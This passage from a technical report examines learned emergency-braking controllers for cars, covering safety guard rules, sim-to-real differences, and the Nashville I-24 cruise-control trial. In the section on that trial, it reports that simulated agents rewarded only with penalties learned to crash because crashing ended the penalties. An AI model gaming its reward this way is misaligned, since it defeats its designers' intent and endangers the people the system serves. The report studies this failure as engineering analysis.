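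It is uncertain whether the agent itself would crash from 10 m. In the simulated run that Sebi shows, the gap shrank from 30 m and settled above the 10 m safe distance. If the recorded data came from runs like that one, the formula describes ordinary following, and its results for emergencies are extrapolations. A straight line would also be a poor fit for a braking DQN, which may not brake at all at 30 m and then brake fully at 12 m. For such a network, an engineer could change one input at a time, for example by moving the pedestrian a metre closer, and see when the highest-scoring action changes. This explains only one decision at a time, so, like random testing, it can miss failures in situations that weren't tested.

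Sebi also ran the formula on two small robot cars on a track about 10 m long. A separate rule stopped the rear robot whenever it came within 15 cm of the front one. The experiment shows that the formula runs on real hardware, but because of that rule, a lack of collisions would not prove that the formula prevents them.

### A written rule as a guard

Engineers can respond to all these difficulties by leaving the learned controller unverified and adding a small written rule that they can verify. The Lund fallback rule works this way, and the rule for a closing gap could too. Before the car goes on sale, a verifier can check whether the network ever breaks this rule, and on the road a guard can check each command and brake fully if one breaks the rule.

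How well this works depends on the braking strength $B$ that the designers assume. At a closing speed of 15 m/s, a guard that assumes 8 m/s² lets the learned controller hold its speed until the gap is 15.6 m. A guard that assumes 4 m/s², to be safe on a wet road, intervenes at 29.6 m. The car takes almost a second to cover the 14 m between those points, and a learned controller could use that second to detect whether a pedestrian keeps walking or turns back. On a dry road, the cautious guard intervenes before the controller can do this, so the car brakes much as it would under the rule alone and the training adds very little.

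The guard that intervenes later has the opposite problem, because it can brake too late. On a wet road where the car can decelerate at only 4 m/s², a guard that intervenes at 15.6 m lets the car hit the obstacle at about 38 km/h. An estimate of grip would help, because the guard could then intervene earlier only when the road is slippery. The Delft shield barely reduced its agent's performance, but only in easy tasks.

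This kind of guard corrects too little braking but not too much, so the Istanbul DQN's early, hard braking would never have broken its rule. Preventing needless braking requires a second rule that forbids hard braking while the danger is low. If that rule also forbids light braking, it rules out one of the more promising things a learned controller can do, which is to slow down a little for someone at the kerb.

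The guard also needs its own source of information. If it uses the same camera-based distance as the learned controller, one error affects both. If that distance were overestimated by 11 m, the size of the error in the rain test, a guard set to step in at 15.6 m would not act until the obstacle was 4.6 m away.

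## How far does simulated success carry over to real vehicles?

A limited search found no published test of a DQN emergency-braking controller on a full-size car. None of the braking studies mentions one in a car on sale, though a carmaker could use one without saying so. Reinforcement learning has controlled real cars in other tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which a learned controller adjusted the cruise control of up to 100 cars on a motorway near Nashville, but Nissan's standard system still did the braking. For emergency stops, the best available guide is a calculation of how real cars differ from simulated ones and how much each difference reduces braking performance.

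### What each difference costs

The table's baseline is a car that brakes at 8 m/s² after a 0.3 s lag and stops from 50 km/h in about 16 m. The table shows how much farther the car would travel if one assumption were wrong. Most of these figures are calculations because the DQN studies report no measured brake delays or tyre grip.

| Difference from the simulation | Assumption | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|
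| Later detection or slower brakes | 0.1 s more delay | 1.4 m |
| Detection and braking as slow as in production cars | 1.17 s delay, the median in Taylor's tests, instead of 0.3 s, with no slowing before full braking | 12 m |
| Slippery road | 4 m/s² instead of 8 | 12 m |
| Steep downhill slope | 10% gradient | 1.7 m |
| Heavy load | 400 kg added to a 1,500 kg car, same brake force | 3.2 m |
| Overestimated distance | Camera errors in Cai and Koutsoukos's simulation | 0.5 m in familiar weather, up to 11 m in heavy rain |

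Slope matters least, so *Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Collision Avoidance* (2024), from Ohio State University, did little harm by setting slope and headwind to zero. The effect of load depends on what the agent commands. The Salento agent commands brake pressure, and the same pressure slows a heavier car less. The Hanyang agent commands a deceleration, which a real brake system could reach in a heavier car by adding pressure, as long as the tyres gripped.

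Delay and grip matter far more, and most simulations assume favourable conditions for both. Castania trained and tested the Turin agent on one straight, dry road at noon, with almost no clouds and no wind, following the Euro NCAP conditions. Castania suggests that the agent could be used in real vehicles for further studies because it needs only a cheap, established sensor. A real car could supply the images, but the agent was not trained or tested in rain, at dusk or on any other road.

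A missed detection is worse than any delay, because the car may not brake at all. The Ohio State agent could not fail in this way, because the researchers took its map of nearby obstacles straight from the simulator. The map reaches only 20 m ahead. A car with a 0.3 s lag can stop within that distance from speeds up to about 56 km/h, but a car with the production delay of 1.17 s can do so only from speeds up to about 39 km/h. The agent also receives the times at which the car and the pedestrian will reach the point where their paths cross, which may give it earlier warning.

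Differences in people's behaviour are harder to express in metres. Suppose that 80% of pedestrians who are about to cross lean towards the road, and 5% of the others do too. In a simulator where half of all pedestrians cross, as in the Hanyang training, 94% of those who lean would cross. On a street where one pedestrian in 1,000 steps out in front of a car, 1.6% of those who lean would do so. On that street, an agent that had learned in the simulator to brake for leaning pedestrians would brake unnecessarily about 98 times in 100, even if its camera and brakes worked perfectly.

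### A car that brakes too well

Castania chose the simulator's Nissan Micra because it stops from 60 km/h in about 12 m, which leaves room to brake at the shortest time-to-collision (TTC) under test. That distance implies a deceleration of

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{16.7^2}{2 \times 12} = 11.6\ \text{m/s}^2$$

or 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity. The thesis converts 60 km/h to 16.2 m/s instead of 16.7, but the lower speed still gives 10.9 m/s². To brake at 11.6 m/s², a car needs a friction coefficient of about 1.2, well above the 1.02 of the US test track.

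With a 0.3 s lag and braking at 8 m/s², a real car needs 22.4 m to stop from 60 km/h, while the simulated Micra needs 12 m. A pedestrian who steps out at a TTC of 1 s is 16.7 m away. The simulated car can stop with 4.7 m to spare, but the real one hits them at 34 km/h even if its controller brakes immediately. At 60 km/h the real car needs a TTC of at least 1.34 s, so no controller could pass the Turin test on it at 1.0 or 1.25 s. The agent hit 30% of crossing pedestrians in simulation and would probably hit more on a real car.

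### A tenth of a second

An extra delay of 0.1 s at 50 km/h uses only 1.4 m of road, but it makes a surprising difference to the impact. Suppose a car would have stopped exactly at the obstacle. If it starts braking $\Delta t$ later, it reaches the obstacle with $v\,\Delta t$ of its braking distance still to go, so it hits at

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{2\,a\,v\,\Delta t}$$

With $a = 8$ m/s² and $v = 13.9$ m/s, a delay of 0.1 s gives an impact speed of 4.7 m/s, or 17 km/h. A delay of 0.2 s gives 24 km/h, and one of 0.3 s gives 29 km/h. These speeds are high because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres.

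The same calculation suggests that the Hanyang agent, with its network unchanged, could need a TTC up to a second longer on a real car to avoid all collisions. In simulation it had no collisions at a TTC of 1.5 s or more, but full braking there seems to have followed the pedestrian's first step within about 0.1 s. With the production delay of 1.17 s and braking at 8 m/s², a car that kept its speed until the pedestrian moved could not stop 3 m short of them at TTCs up to 1.9 s, whatever its speed. It could do so from every speed between 10 and 60 km/h only at TTCs of 2.5 s or more. This estimate is pessimistic, because the Hanyang agent may slow down before the pedestrian moves and production systems may delay full braking on purpose.

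### Training for a car that nobody has measured

A common way to prepare an agent for these differences is to randomise the physics, drawing a new mass, friction coefficient or brake delay at the start of each training episode so that the agent has to learn a policy that works for all of them. If the agent can't infer which values were drawn, it has to brake early enough for the worst case. For example, if decelerations range from 4 to 8 m/s², it must start braking about 28 m away at 50 km/h to be safe on a slippery road, which is nearly a second earlier than necessary on a dry one.

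An agent that receives its own recent commands and speeds could learn how the car responds by braking lightly. This should reveal a heavy load or slow brakes, but not poor grip, because a car can brake at 2.9 m/s² equally well on a dry road and on one that allows only 4 m/s².

*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) applies the idea to car following. The agent drives the third car in a line whose leader replays speeds recorded in US government test cycles. The agent's car can vary in mass, drag, engine output, engine response and tyre friction. The agent is rewarded for smooth following that damps the leader's changes of speed, so success would show that it can adapt to an unfamiliar car, but not that it can stop one in an emergency.

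In braking research the variation has been narrower. Chen and colleagues trained a DDPG agent to drive the middle vehicle of three. In training, they placed the vehicles about 18 m apart, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m in each position. The leader braked at an average of 7.5 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.2, so about 95% of its stops fell between 7.1 and 7.9 m/s². These settings do not vary the agent's own brakes or tyres, which would change when the controller moved to a real car.

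A related method is to add noise and delay to the signals during training. The Hanyang training included slight position noise and the Salento training a command delay, but neither group tested its controller on a car. Jang and colleagues mention an earlier project in which an agent trained with a little artificial sensor noise transferred directly from a simulated roundabout to a small-scale model town. This is weak evidence for braking in full-size cars, because a model car stops within centimetres.

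### Learning from recorded driving

Researchers can replay real traffic in simulation instead of guessing how it behaves. The Nashville researchers drove an instrumented car along a 14.5 km stretch of Interstate 24 (I-24) and recorded its speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap between them. In their one-lane simulator, the lead vehicle repeats one of these recorded drives, and a mathematical model of human driving controls the ordinary cars behind it. The researchers therefore don't have to tune a full simulation of the motorway, with its many lanes and thousands of vehicles.

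There is some evidence that success in simulation carries over to real vehicles. Before the large trial, Jang and colleagues put a learned controller on four cars on I-24, then replayed the drives in the simulator. They report that the simulator matched the road closely. However, recordings of commuters contain few emergency stops, so the match mostly covers conditions in which a braking controller rarely has to act.

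Recorded data can also correct sensor errors. Chen and colleagues noticed that a camera-based detector misplaces the centre of a vehicle, especially one far away. They collected 30 minutes of rear-camera video, paired each detected position with the true one, and trained a small network to predict the true position from the detected one. But the video came from the CARLA simulator, so the network learned to correct the errors of a simulated camera. The researchers note that a real car with satellite positioning could supply the same kind of pairs, which would be an easy next step.

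Offline reinforcement learning relies on recordings even more, because the agent learns from stored data without practising in a simulator. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) applies it to braking for pedestrians hidden at a crossing. Offline learning has trouble with actions that are rare in the recordings, such as full braking.

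### Leaving the physics to another controller

Some researchers have the learned policy choose only a speed or a path, and a conventional controller in the car works out the pedal and steering commands.

*MILER* (2026) tested such a policy on two vehicles that differed in mass, steering and acceleration limits, and camera mounting. Training used only the wheelbase of one vehicle, and conventional control loops in each vehicle handled speed and steering. Both drove a 3 km test track with hairpins, trees and construction barriers at up to 33.6 km/h, one on a dry day and the other on a rainy evening. Each drove three laps without human intervention, except that the second vehicle stopped on its last lap because its obstacle prediction was too cautious, which would count as false braking in a braking system.

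*Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) separates the two jobs further by having the learned policy drive a virtual car whose path the real car follows. After the start of the run, the real car stayed within 10 cm of that path sideways at speeds up to about 40 km/h. The virtual car pauses when the real one falls behind, which keeps them together along the path. This suits ordinary driving, but an emergency stop depends almost entirely on controlling distance along the path, and pausing the virtual car does not give the real one more time to avoid a pedestrian.

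Real driving data also helps if the controller trains in a simulator first. *Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing* (2026) trained a controller for a full-size race car on simulated laps plus 11 minutes of real driving, made up of set manoeuvres such as full-throttle acceleration and circles. On an oval track, the car failed less often as the researchers added data from its own runs. When they trained the controller on the real data alone, the car drove erratically and they stopped the test for safety. A race team can accept failed laps while the controller adapts, but failures are much harder to accept when the car has to stop for people.

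*REAP* (2026) instead makes the simulator more realistic by rebuilding real scenes in 3D from recorded images. An agent that learned to park in these scenes then parked a real car, even in a narrow mechanical bay. The researchers say their design improves safety in practice but does not guarantee it, and they recommend adding a fixed safety filter or a fallback planner, similar to the guards for braking controllers. Parking also takes place at walking pace, when a car travels only about 15 cm in a tenth of a second.

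A lower collision rate after a driving agent is adapted for transfer can be misleading. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) prepared three learned driving agents for transfer by changing their view of the scene and their commands in stages. One had crashed in 85–95% of its training episodes under the original set-up but looked much safer under the new one. The researchers attribute most of that improvement to shorter, more cautious episodes rather than better avoidance of danger.

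### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

The goal of the Nashville trial in November 2022 was to smooth stop-and-go waves, in which dense traffic slows and speeds up for no visible reason. A car that leaves a larger gap and holds a steadier speed can absorb part of a wave, so the drivers behind it brake less and use less fuel.

The researchers trained the controller with PPO. It chooses the speed setting of the Nissan Rogue's standard cruise control and one of three gap settings (about 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 s), rather than operating the pedals. One network works below 60 mph (97 km/h) and another above it. An earlier design commanded acceleration directly and received the gap to the vehicle ahead, but the team gave it up so that it could equip nearly 100 cars instead of a few. Instead of the gap, the final networks receive only a flag for whether there is a vehicle within about 80 m.

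Several limits stood between the network and the road:

- The speed setting had to stay between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second.
- It also had to stay between 20 and 73 mph (32 and 117 km/h), so the network could never ask the car to stop.
- Nissan's cruise control kept its own distance from the vehicle ahead and did all the braking.
- A trained driver sat at the wheel, and the networks worked only on the westbound side.

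The simulator had already exposed one fault in the reward. In the first version every term was a penalty for fuel use or acceleration, and the simulated cars crashed because a crash ended the penalties. Adding a point for each step did not stop the crashes. They stopped when the researchers also counted the fuel used by the 24 cars behind and made the agent look further ahead. A braking agent that receives only penalties could also learn to crash if its crash penalty were too small.

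Other faults appeared only on real cars. The controller needed the car's recent accelerations, which the team could not read directly from the car's internal network, so it estimated them by averaging the last four changes in speed. This average, taken over 0.4 s, lags the car's true acceleration by about 0.2 s. The delay is harmless in cruise control, but an emergency brake that had to wait for the average would lose 2.8 m at 50 km/h.

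On the first day, the cruise control also responded with a lag, and its speed setting jumped to 59 mph (95 km/h) when the car was stationary. The final limits capped a stationary car's setting at 20 mph. The software also had trouble telling which way a stopped car was facing, because it compared successive satellite positions, which shift slightly even when the car is still. On Wednesday it still mistook some eastbound locations for westbound ones. The central server that sent traffic information failed for about ten minutes that day and answered slowly or not at all on Thursday. The team reported no problems on Friday, when all 100 cars ran the controller.

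These problems came from the signals going into the neural network, the commands coming out and the server, not from the network's training. Before the trial, the team had confirmed that the network gave the same outputs in the car's software as in the original program. A DQN study that assumes perfect positions and instant brakes leaves out all three sources of failure.

### What the trial showed about following and braking

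The traffic results are encouraging but preliminary. Cameras along 4.2 miles of I-24 tracked every vehicle, and Jang and colleagues compared vehicles at different distances behind a controlled car. Those close behind had less varied speeds and used less fuel on average than those farther back. On Friday morning, a measure of the spread of speeds and accelerations in slower traffic was 29% smaller within 300 m of a controlled car than between 300 and 600 m. But the vehicles close behind were also slower on average, which would itself change their fuel use.

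In simulation, fuel economy rose by 9.1% in a congested scenario with one controlled car in 25. The trial has no equivalent figure, because nobody can know how the same traffic would have flowed without the controlled cars. The team stopped running them on Tuesday because of bad weather, so the traffic without them is a poor comparison. Comparing controlled cars with other cars in the trial could also mislead, because a controlled car might happen to be in a calmer part of the traffic.

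A simple written speed rule called FollowerStopper has had a similar effect. In an earlier experiment that Jang and colleagues describe, 21 people drove round a circular track until traffic waves formed. When FollowerStopper took over one of the cars, speed variation fell by 50–80% and fuel use by 20–40%. A ring is much easier than a motorway because every driver is always close behind the controlled car. But the result suggests that some of what transferred to I-24 was the strategy of leaving room, which doesn't require learning.

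The trial's design limits what it can show about emergency braking. The abandoned acceleration controller could slow at no more than 3 m/s², about the lightest braking of the Hanyang agent, and its simulated failsafe used the same rate. With both vehicles travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the failsafe stepped in at a gap of 30 m. If the leader then braked at 8 m/s², it would stop in 56 m while the car behind needed 150 m, so they would collide. This was acceptable because the failsafe was a training aid and the real cars had their own protection. The trial shows that engineers can safely put a learned controller on a public motorway if a conventional system handles emergencies, but an emergency-braking DQN would have to handle them itself.

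### How far a braking DQN has got

Developers usually test a controller in several stages between the simulator and the road, replacing one simulated part at a time with a real one. In *model in the loop*, the controller and the car are both simulated. In *software in the loop*, the program that will run in the car controls a simulated car, which can reveal faults introduced when the network was converted into that program. *Hardware in the loop* adds the car's actual control unit, with real signals and delays. After that, a real car can react to virtual traffic on an empty site, then to physical dummies on a test track, and finally to other people on public roads.

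*Vehicle-in-Virtual-Environment (VVE) Based Autonomous Driving Function Development and Evaluation Methodology* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes such a sequence at Ohio State University, using a double DQN that brakes for pedestrians as its example.

| Stage | Real parts | What the researchers ran |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | None | Training of the double DQN and a stop from 15 m/s |
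| Hardware in the loop | Control unit and its connections | The double DQN, stopping from 15 m/s |
| Real car in virtual traffic | Car, brakes, tyres and road | A human driver, to check that the real and virtual cars moved together |
| Public road | Everything | Nothing |

The agent chooses among fixed combinations of steering, throttle and brake. It trained for 1,500 episodes on a street where two pedestrians walk back and forth over a crossing, and its average reward levelled off after about 800. In the test from 15 m/s (54 km/h), it slowed smoothly at first, then braked abruptly at low speed and stopped. At no point were the car and a pedestrian both within 4 s of the place where their paths met, although the researchers call this emergency braking. At 15 m/s, a car covers 60 m in 4 s and can stop in that distance by braking at less than 2 m/s², so the test is closer to a normal stop at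 a crossing than to the Hanyang encounters.

With the real control unit, the agent again stopped before the crossing and braked sharply at the end. This is useful evidence that the network can run on car hardware in real time. But the researchers show only one run and report neither a collision rate nor the delay the hardware added. Their conclusion also describes the hardware stage differently, as a test of a conventional path-following controller. The simulated car and the virtual street could not start at exactly the same moment, which caused small differences in the results.

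They also warn that their vehicle model can be inaccurate when the speed is exactly zero or the inputs are very large. They treat this as a technical limitation to fix later, but an emergency stop involves a very large brake input and ends at zero speed, so the model is least reliable in the manoeuvre that a braking agent most needs to practise.

In the next stage, an on-board computer uses satellite positioning to track the real car and moves a virtual car through a CARLA street to match. Virtual sensors on that car send their detections to the real control unit, so the real car can brake for a simulated pedestrian. A real pedestrian can also take part from a separate open space, carrying a phone that transmits their movements. This would test the brake lag, tyres and load of a real car without endangering anybody, but not whether a camera can detect a person in the rain, because the sensor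 data still come from the simulator. When the paper appeared, the researchers had compared only the paths of the real and virtual cars, which overlapped, and the full test of the collision-avoidance agent was still in progress.
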